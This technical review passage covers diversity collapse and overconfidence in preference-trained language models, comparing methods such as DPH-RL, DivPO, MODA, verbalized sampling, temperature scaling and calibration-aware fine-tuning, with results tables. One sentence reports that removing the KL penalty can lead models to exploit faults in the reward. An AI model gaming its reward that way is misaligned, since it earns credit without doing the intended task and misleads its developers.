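*The Choice of Divergence* reports good results with forward KL, but its method, diversity-preserving hybrid reinforcement learning (DPH-RL), uses the divergence in an unusual way. Its results therefore may not conflict with the claim by GX-Chen and colleagues that forward KL doesn't by itself keep outputs varied.

Before training, the model attempts every problem eight times. The developer sets aside the problems it nearly always solves and saves its correct solutions to them. On the remaining problems, the model trains for reward, with no penalty for drifting from its original version. On the problems set aside, it trains only to stay close to that version. When forward KL is used to measure closeness, this amounts to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the saved solutions, which the paper compares to rehearsal.

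GX-Chen and colleagues analyse an objective in which reward and penalty compete on the same prompt. DPH-RL applies them to different prompts, so a small difference in reward can't outweigh the penalty on a problem the model already solves reliably. Both results can therefore be right. Neither use of forward KL makes a rare correct answer more common, since training a model to reproduce its old solutions also preserves their 90–10 split.

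The main experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B to write database queries, using a dataset called Bird. Spider is a second set of database questions, and the last column averages six mathematics tests with between 8 and 64 attempts per problem:

| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, 16 tries | Spider, 16 tries | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
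| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

On Bird itself, reverse and forward KL did equally well over 16 tries, and no method in the table matched the untrained model. The advantage of DPH-RL appears on Spider and in mathematics, where it kept the model from losing abilities it already had. These scores measure how many problems had at least one correct attempt, so they don't show how different the correct attempts were.

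The comparison with reverse KL changes both the divergence and the problems it applies to, so the runs with α-divergences show the effect of the divergence more clearly. Increasing α from 0.2 to 0.8, which is closer to forward KL, raised the result over 16 tries from 69.1% to 70.4% on Bird and from 80.1% to 83.6% on Spider. The direction of the divergence seems to matter a little, and treating mastered problems separately may matter more. The paper recommends using Jensen–Shannon divergence and rehearsing only problems that the model solves in all eight attempts. This requires extra sampling before training but removes the need to run the reference model during training.

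A simpler option is to weaken the penalty, remove it or reduce it gradually. *SAGE* (2026) surveys these methods and notes that they can help models solve more problems over many tries. But they often destabilise training, which leads models to exploit faults in the reward or get fewer problems right on the first try.

### Choosing pairs and numbering modes

Diverse preference optimisation (DivPO), which Lanchantin and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the DPO loss but changes how preference pairs are chosen. A developer samples several responses to each prompt, scores their quality and measures how unusual each one is compared with the others. The most unusual response above a quality threshold becomes the preferred one, and the least unusual response below a quality threshold becomes the rejected one.

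Suppose a request for a short story produces five good stories about doctors, one good story about a lighthouse keeper, two poor stories about doctors and one poor story about a beekeeper. Pairing the best response with the worst would usually make a doctor story the preferred response. DivPO instead uses the lighthouse keeper story as the preferred response and a poor doctor story as the rejected one.

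This choice also reduces the risk of squeezing, because DivPO's rejected responses are common by design. But the loss still has no finite target, so training for long on fixed pairs could change the model's usual answer from "doctor" to "lighthouse keeper". Sampling new pools of responses would correct this, because "lighthouse keeper" would no longer be unusual.

DivPO also depends on a quality score that gives low marks to unusual but bad responses. It selects among good responses by rarity, so its training pairs don't record what share of people prefer each one. This makes it unsuitable for training a model to represent views in proportion to how many people hold them.

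*Forty Shades of Blue* introduces MODA, which uses reinforcement learning to train one model to respond differently depending on a number in the prompt. The developer doesn't assign meanings to the numbers. A response earns the reward for being different only if it passes a quality threshold, which the developer sets for each prompt by comparison with a frozen reference model. Without this condition, a model could earn the reward by switching language, rambling or ignoring the question. The paper reports more varied responses, as measured by sentence embeddings.

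A model with numbered modes can offer varied answers even if each mode has a narrow distribution. For example, ten modes that each give a single answer provide up to ten answers. But the application has to vary the mode number, because a user who always gets mode 1 sees a collapsed model. If the application picks each mode equally often, how often an answer appears depends on how many modes give it, which needn't match the share of people who prefer it.

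### Which method suits which need

The targets differ even in simple cases. The next table gives the shares of two answers at β = 0.1 in two such cases. In the first, the answers are equally good and the reference model favours one by 90–10. In the second, people prefer one by 80–20 and the reference model gives both equal probability. Both answers pass MARA's threshold.

| Objective | Equally good, reference 90–10 | 80–20 preference, even reference |
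|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, including DPO | 90–10 | 99.9999–0.0001 |
| Forward KL | 90–10 | 96.5–3.5 |
| SPL, α = 1 | 55–45 | 80–20 |
| Preference matching | 50–50 | 80–20 |
| MARA | 50–50 | 50–50 |

Inverse probability scaling without a KL penalty also gives 50–50 in the first case. In the second case, its result depends on how the developer converts preferences into positive rewards.

| Need | Method | Tested with | Main drawback |
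|---|---|---|---|
| Views in proportion | SPL with α near 1 | DPO-style loss, but not for proportionality | quality falls as α rises |
| Views in proportion | Preference matching | reinforcement learning only | large mismatch remains, and the reward model must be right |
| Varied correct solutions | SPL with α slightly above β | DPO-style loss | fewer problems solved on the first try |
| Varied correct solutions | MARA | reinforcement learning only | ignores differences in quality above the threshold |
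| Varied correct solutions | Inverse probability scaling | reinforcement learning only | must recognise when two answers are the same |
| Solutions the model already had | DPH-RL | reinforcement learning only | keeps the reference model's bias |
| Varied stories and ideas | DivPO | DPO loss | needs reliable scores for quality and rarity |
| Varied stories and ideas | MODA | reinforcement learning only | the application must vary the mode |
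| Calibrated answers | SPL | DPO-style loss, on multiple-choice questions | ordinary temperature may do as well |

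## Repairing a model after preference training

A developer who downloads a finished model usually can't repeat its preference training, because the SFT checkpoint or the preference pairs are missing. Some repairs are still possible. Rescaling the model's confidence requires its token probabilities, further fine-tuning requires its weights, and changing the prompt requires neither.

### Temperature scaling

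Temperature scaling adjusts the model's confidence, rather than its sampling, by dividing every logit by a temperature T before the softmax. To fit T, a developer tests a range of values on questions with known answers that were not in the training data and keeps the value with the lowest calibration error.

Suppose a model answers yes/no questions with 95% confidence but gets only 75% of them right. Its odds are 19 to 1 and should be 3 to 1, so dividing log 19 by the temperature T must give log 3. That gives T = 2.94/1.10 = 2.68. The same T turns a confidence of 99% into 85%, and 70% into 58%.

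Dividing all logits by one positive number keeps them in the same order, so the model picks the same option as before and its accuracy doesn't change. With two options, the order of confidence across questions stays the same too, and so does AUROC. A model that was poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones remains poor at it. (With four options, the order across questions can shift a little.)

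A single temperature also can't correct errors of different sizes. If half of the answers given with 95% confidence are about history and 90% of those are right, while the other half are about law and 60% are right, the fitted temperature gives 75% confidence for both, which is still too high for law.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues tried to repair four overconfident models. Temperature scaling lowered ECE on mixed exam questions by 42% for Llama 3.1 8B Tulu, from 0.195 to 0.113, and by 57–60% for the other three. On ARC-Challenge, which was not used to fit the temperature, ECE fell by 74% for Vicuna but only 12% for OLMo 2.

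A temperature that repairs one-letter answers can ruin long ones. When a developer reads the probabilities of A, B, C and D, all other tokens drop out of the calculation. When the model writes text, every token in the vocabulary is a candidate at every step. In a simple case, one sensible token has a probability of 99.95%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.05% equally:

| Temperature | Chance of a nonsensical token at each step | Chance that 200 tokens include none |
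|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 90% |
| 1.2 | 1.1% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 19% | practically 0 |

Each nonsensical token is still extremely unlikely at a temperature of 1.5, but there are 50,000 of them. Once the model writes one, it also has to continue from damaged text.

### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao, Hou and colleagues propose calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), which is SFT on exam questions with the correct letter as the only target. They used 3,000 questions from MMLU and two other collections and trained for five epochs. The loss is −log of the probability of the correct letter, so it penalises confident mistakes most. A model that gives the correct letter a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6, compared with 1.4 if it gives 25%. Training greatly reduced confidence in wrong answers while slightly raising it in right ones, which temperature scaling can't do.

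A second version, regularised CFT (RCFT), also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. This raised accuracy considerably but made calibration harder to keep, so RCFT adds a calibration term to the loss. After each round, the algorithm groups the training questions by confidence and measures the accuracy of each group. The calibration term penalises the squared difference between the model's probabilities and targets based on that accuracy. If a group has an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 75%, the penalty pulls confidence in the chosen option towards 75%. Both parts of the loss are necessary. Without the calibration term, the model reached 90% accuracy but was poorly calibrated. With the calibration term alone, it drifted to random guessing, which has almost no calibration error but an accuracy of 25%.

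The results for the Tulu model were:

| Repair | ECE, mixed questions | Accuracy | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after DPO) | 0.195 | 62.3% | 0.121 | 78.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.113 | 62.3% | 0.068 | 78.1% |
| SFT with label smoothing | 0.190 | 63.7% | 0.101 | 71.2% |
| CFT | 0.024 | 64.1% | 0.069 | 80.0% |
| RCFT | 0.090 | 83.4% | 0.081 | 79.9% |

CFT calibrates models much better than temperature scaling on questions like those in its training data. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling did equally well for the Tulu model and better for Vicuna (0.022 against 0.033), while CFT was clearly better for OLMo 2 and Mistral. When ECE was computed from the probabilities of all four options instead of only the chosen one, temperature scaling beat CFT on the mixed questions for all four models.

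RCFT's extra training seems to have taught the models something specific to the three collections in the training set, so its 21-point accuracy gain may not reflect a general improvement. On ARC-Challenge, RCFT was no more accurate than CFT, and the pattern was similar for the other models.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues explain the two versions with an accuracy threshold, defined as the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Models below the threshold are in the calibratable regime and can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while models above it are in the non-calibratable regime and always have some calibration error. For well-trained models, they bound ECE by twice the distance between the model's accuracy and the threshold. With a threshold of 60%, a model with 55% accuracy would have an ECE of at most 0.10, and one with 70% accuracy would have an ECE above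 0 and at most 0.20. They place most preference-trained models below the threshold and models after RCFT above it.

High accuracy doesn't rule out calibration, because reporting the model's overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer gives an ECE of zero at any accuracy. The theory behind this threshold concerns the probabilities that a given architecture and training method can produce, and Xiao, Hou and colleagues leave open how to find the threshold for a real model.

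Neither CFT nor RCFT did much damage to the response quality gained from preference training. GPT-4 compared the repaired models' responses with the originals' on AlpacaEval prompts, and the CFT models won 52% of comparisons for Tulu, 62% for OLMo 2, 47% for Mistral and 46% for Vicuna. The RCFT models won between 46% and 50%. On Arena-Hard, Tulu scored 44.6% before the repair, 45.0% after CFT and 43.6% after RCFT.

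Xiao, Hou and colleagues tested calibration only on multiple-choice questions and left free-form answers to later work. A model that has learned to give well-calibrated probabilities for four answer options may still be overconfident when it writes a paragraph.

### A final round of SFT on the model's own answers

Xie and colleagues also cover open questions. The SFT run in their comparison of SFT, GRPO and DPO was a repair, because Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning. They recommend a similar short final round of SFT for any model that has been through reinforcement learning.

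For tasks with fixed options, the training data used the original labels. For grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), it used the model's first solution with the right result, out of several samples. For trivia, it used the first sampled answer that contained an accepted one. The data also included a mix of the model's right and wrong answers, to train it to reply "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each was correct. Teaching the model to judge its own work this way requires wrong answers as much as right ones.

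SFT on the model's own correct solutions worked much better than SFT on the dataset's original solutions. The starting model solved 92.5% of GSM8K problems. It solved 83.1% after training on the original solutions and 94.6% after training on its own. The original solutions are correct, but their style differs from the model's, so training on them disrupted a way of reasoning that already worked. The model did lose a little knowledge in the repair, with accuracy on trivia without documents falling from 54.2% to 52.5%.

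One experiment tested whether better confidence estimates are useful by measuring how much a system's accuracy on trivia improves if it looks up documents when the model's confidence is below a threshold. After a lookup, the model answers again, and the system keeps the answer with the higher confidence.

| Model | Threshold | Questions looked up | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 0.01 | 21.5% | 7.9 |
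| Before SFT | 0.90 | 30.6% | 10.6 |
| Before SFT | always look up | 100% | 17.8 |
| After SFT | 0.20 | 19.4% | 8.3 |
| After SFT | 0.70 | 57.6% | 18.75 |
| After SFT | always look up | 100% | 19.75 |

With a threshold of 0.70, the repaired model needed 58% of the lookups to get 95% of the possible gain. No ordinary threshold achieved 95% with the original model, whose confidence was all-or-nothing. The two models differ much less at similar numbers of lookups. The repaired model gained 8.3 points by looking up 19.4% of questions, and the original gained 7.9 points by looking up 21.5%.

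Temperature scaling might have delivered part of this benefit with less compute. It would have spread out the original model's confidences and given the operator a usable threshold. It would not have improved their ranking, because the confidence comes from a choice between two tokens. SFT raised AUROC on these questions from 0.829 to 0.908, which only new training could do. Xie and colleagues don't report a temperature-scaled baseline, so the size of SFT's advantage over temperature scaling is unknown.

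### Sampling rules for a collapsed model

Sampling rules such as min-p are meant to make high temperatures usable by discarding unlikely tokens. Min-p keeps a token only if its probability is at least a set fraction, such as a tenth, of the most likely token's probability. With probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 4%, the cutoff is 5% and min-p keeps the first three tokens. If the model gives one token 95%, the cutoff rises to 9.5% and min-p keeps only that token. In the first example, applying a temperature of 3 after the cutoff changes the three remaining probabilities to 41%, 35% and 24%, and the discarded tokens still can't be sampled.

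When Slocum and colleagues compared such rules with soft preference learning, they sampled a DPO-trained Mistral 7B up to the temperature beyond which nearly all of its text was nonsense:

| Rule | Tokens kept | Highest temperature tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | all | 1.5 |
| Top-p, 0.9 | the most likely tokens, up to 90% in total | 1.7 |
| Top-k, 180 | the 180 most likely | 2.5 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | those at least a tenth as likely as the leader | 4 |

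A higher usable temperature doesn't necessarily bring more variety, because the cutoff also discards good tokens. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested extreme temperatures on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They measured variety with a Vendi score that counts only responses whose quality is at least 95% of the average under ordinary sampling. On chat prompts, a temperature of 3 with sampling limited to the ten most likely tokens raised the score from 2.41 to 3.28. On creative writing, the same setting lowered it from 5.25 to 3.07, and keeping twenty tokens lowered it to 0.44, because hardly any stories were still good enough to count.

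Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sampling More, Getting Less* why better cutoffs won't solve this. They took prompts from NoveltyBench, forced a model to continue with tokens from far down its ranking, let it finish each response and had a judge model mark the results as valid or not. Good and bad tokens were mixed throughout the ranking, so a strict cutoff loses good continuations and a loose one admits bad ones. The losses multiply over a long response. If a cutoff keeps 80% of the good continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 1% of the good responses remain reachable. They prove that this share shrinks exponentially with response length for any rule that keeps only the top of the model's own ranking, even one that chooses a new cutoff at every step.

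This proof doesn't apply to conformative decoding, which changes the ranking. Peeperkorn and colleagues, whose story experiments traced the loss of variety to DPO, proposed using the more varied base model to guide the tuned model's choice of tokens. They report that this usually increased diversity and kept or improved quality. The method requires running both models, so someone who has only the tuned model can't use it. *Gacha Decoding* and the main tests of the prompting method below don't include it, so it is hard to say how the gains compare.

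*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) uses the base model only once, by copying some of its layers back into the tuned model. On open-ended questions, copying a selected block of layers gave better coverage of the correct answers than copying the same number of layers at the start or end of the network.

### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) changes the request rather than the token probabilities. For example, it asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of one joke. A collapsed model nearly always gives its most likely reply, so it tends to answer a request for one joke with the same joke every time. But the most likely reply to a request for five is a list, and a list that repeated one joke five times would be strange, so even a collapsed model can produce variety.

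They collected 30 responses to each of 100 prompts per task from a range of commercial and open models. The table gives the average distance in meaning, in percent:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Reasoning first, then five with probabilities | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

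Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for a list of responses with their probabilities, gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one response. Asking for a list without probabilities produced most of that gain. Human raters saw a clearer benefit from the probabilities. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the variety of stories at 2.74 for single responses, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities.

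The basic version lowered quality somewhat, mostly in smaller models, but the variety was still useful for generating training data. *Verbalized Sampling* used each type of request to have GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition-style mathematics questions, then fine-tuned other models on them. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 40.7% on three mathematics tests before fine-tuning. Its average fell to 34.5% after training on questions requested one at a time, but rose to 42.1% with questions requested as lists and 45.5% with questions from verbalized sampling.

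Later tests cast doubt on whether the stated probabilities help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured how much of the set of possible answers each prompt covered. With up to 50 answers from GPT-4o, asking for all the answers covered 89.8%, the same request with probabilities covered 84.3%, and the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 68.6%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 88.6%, 89.8% and 79.2%, in the same order. Geng and colleagues also found that plain lists often did better. They suspect this is because they tuned list length and collected up to 512 responses per prompt, while earlier work used about 8 to 32.

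The choice of diversity measure may also matter. If a model returned the same five unrelated jokes in each of six lists, 83% of all pairs would still be different jokes, so the average distance would be 0.83, compared with 1 if all 30 jokes were unrelated. The Vendi score, which Geng and colleagues used, would fall from 30 to 5. Average distance changes little with repetition between lists, which grows with the number of lists.

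Their own method avoids it by using a random number generator to make the random choices instead of the model. For a story about a dog, the model first names the decisions to make, such as the setting. It lists several settings, the generator picks one, and the model lists options for the next decision given that choice. After the last decision, it writes the story. With Claude Opus 4.8 on chat prompts, about 55 responses from this method covered as many kinds of answer as 256 from lists, and about 12 covered as many as 256 from verbalized sampling.

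The external randomness is essential. When Claude chose from its own lists, the diversity score fell from 10.6 to 5.3 because Claude favoured options near the middle. This fits the finding in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. If a model can list the options but can't choose among them at random, using an external source of randomness to choose is enough.

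However, the generator picks each listed option equally often. That works for stories, but on a contested question it would present a view held by 5% of people as often as one held by 60%. A developer who wants preference calibration would have to supply the true share of people who hold each view, since the model's stated probabilities may be wrong.

### Can a collapse be undone at inference?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their Olmo 3 study that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". *Verbalized Sampling* concludes that it can be mitigated at inference time, and reports recovering 66.8% of the base model's diversity in creative writing.

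The two studies tested different things. Karouzos and colleagues only switched off the written reasoning of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which restored almost no variety. They didn't ask for lists or try other temperatures. *Verbalized Sampling* changed the prompts, let the model see its earlier answers in the list, and mostly tested much larger models, which benefited more.

The broad claim goes beyond the evidence for it. The Olmo experiment supports a narrower claim, that an ordinary prompt sampled in the ordinary way will keep producing uniform answers, and the proof about cutoffs also suggests this. But the lists show that many of the missing answers are still in the model. The lists still lacked a third of the base model's diversity, and a prompt can't recover an answer that the model can no longer list.

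Changing the model's default distribution of answers takes training, and SFT on human answers can do it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures how often two answers from a model match, divided by how often two answers from the target population match. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do. On three large opinion surveys, three of four small instruction-tuned models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough survey answers to train on, all four came close to 1. On programming problems, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64, and SFT moved them towards 1 from both sides, including those below 1, which were too varied. The developer needs many answers from the right population, and the trained model is only as representative as that sample.

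### What to try first

It makes sense to start repairing a miscalibrated model with temperature scaling, fitted on questions from the intended use and then tested on fresh questions separately for each subject. If errors remain large in some subjects, or if right and wrong answers have similar confidence, the next step is supervised fine-tuning. Training on the correct answer letters is enough for multiple-choice questions, but open questions require training on the model's own correct solutions and practice at judging them. Refitting the temperature afterwards can remove the remaining error.

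The easiest way to test a collapsed model is to ask it for a list. If the list contains good alternatives, the application can request lists and pick from them at random, or make the random choices step by step when it needs hundreds of responses. If it doesn't, or if ordinary prompts must give varied answers, the developer has to change the model or its decoding. Conformative decoding and restoring layers both require the base model, and SFT requires human answers. Raising the temperature is worth trying only for short outputs.

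When a model is both miscalibrated and mode-collapsed, variety should be restored first and calibration last, because any change to the weights or the prompt format can make a fitted temperature wrong. It is risky to use a temperature fitted on exam answers for writing text. SFT on the model's own correct answers is also risky because it may preserve the collapse, since a collapsed model gives nearly the same solution every time. Drawing those answers from lists might avoid this. Geng and colleagues suggest training models on their varied outputs but haven't tested it.
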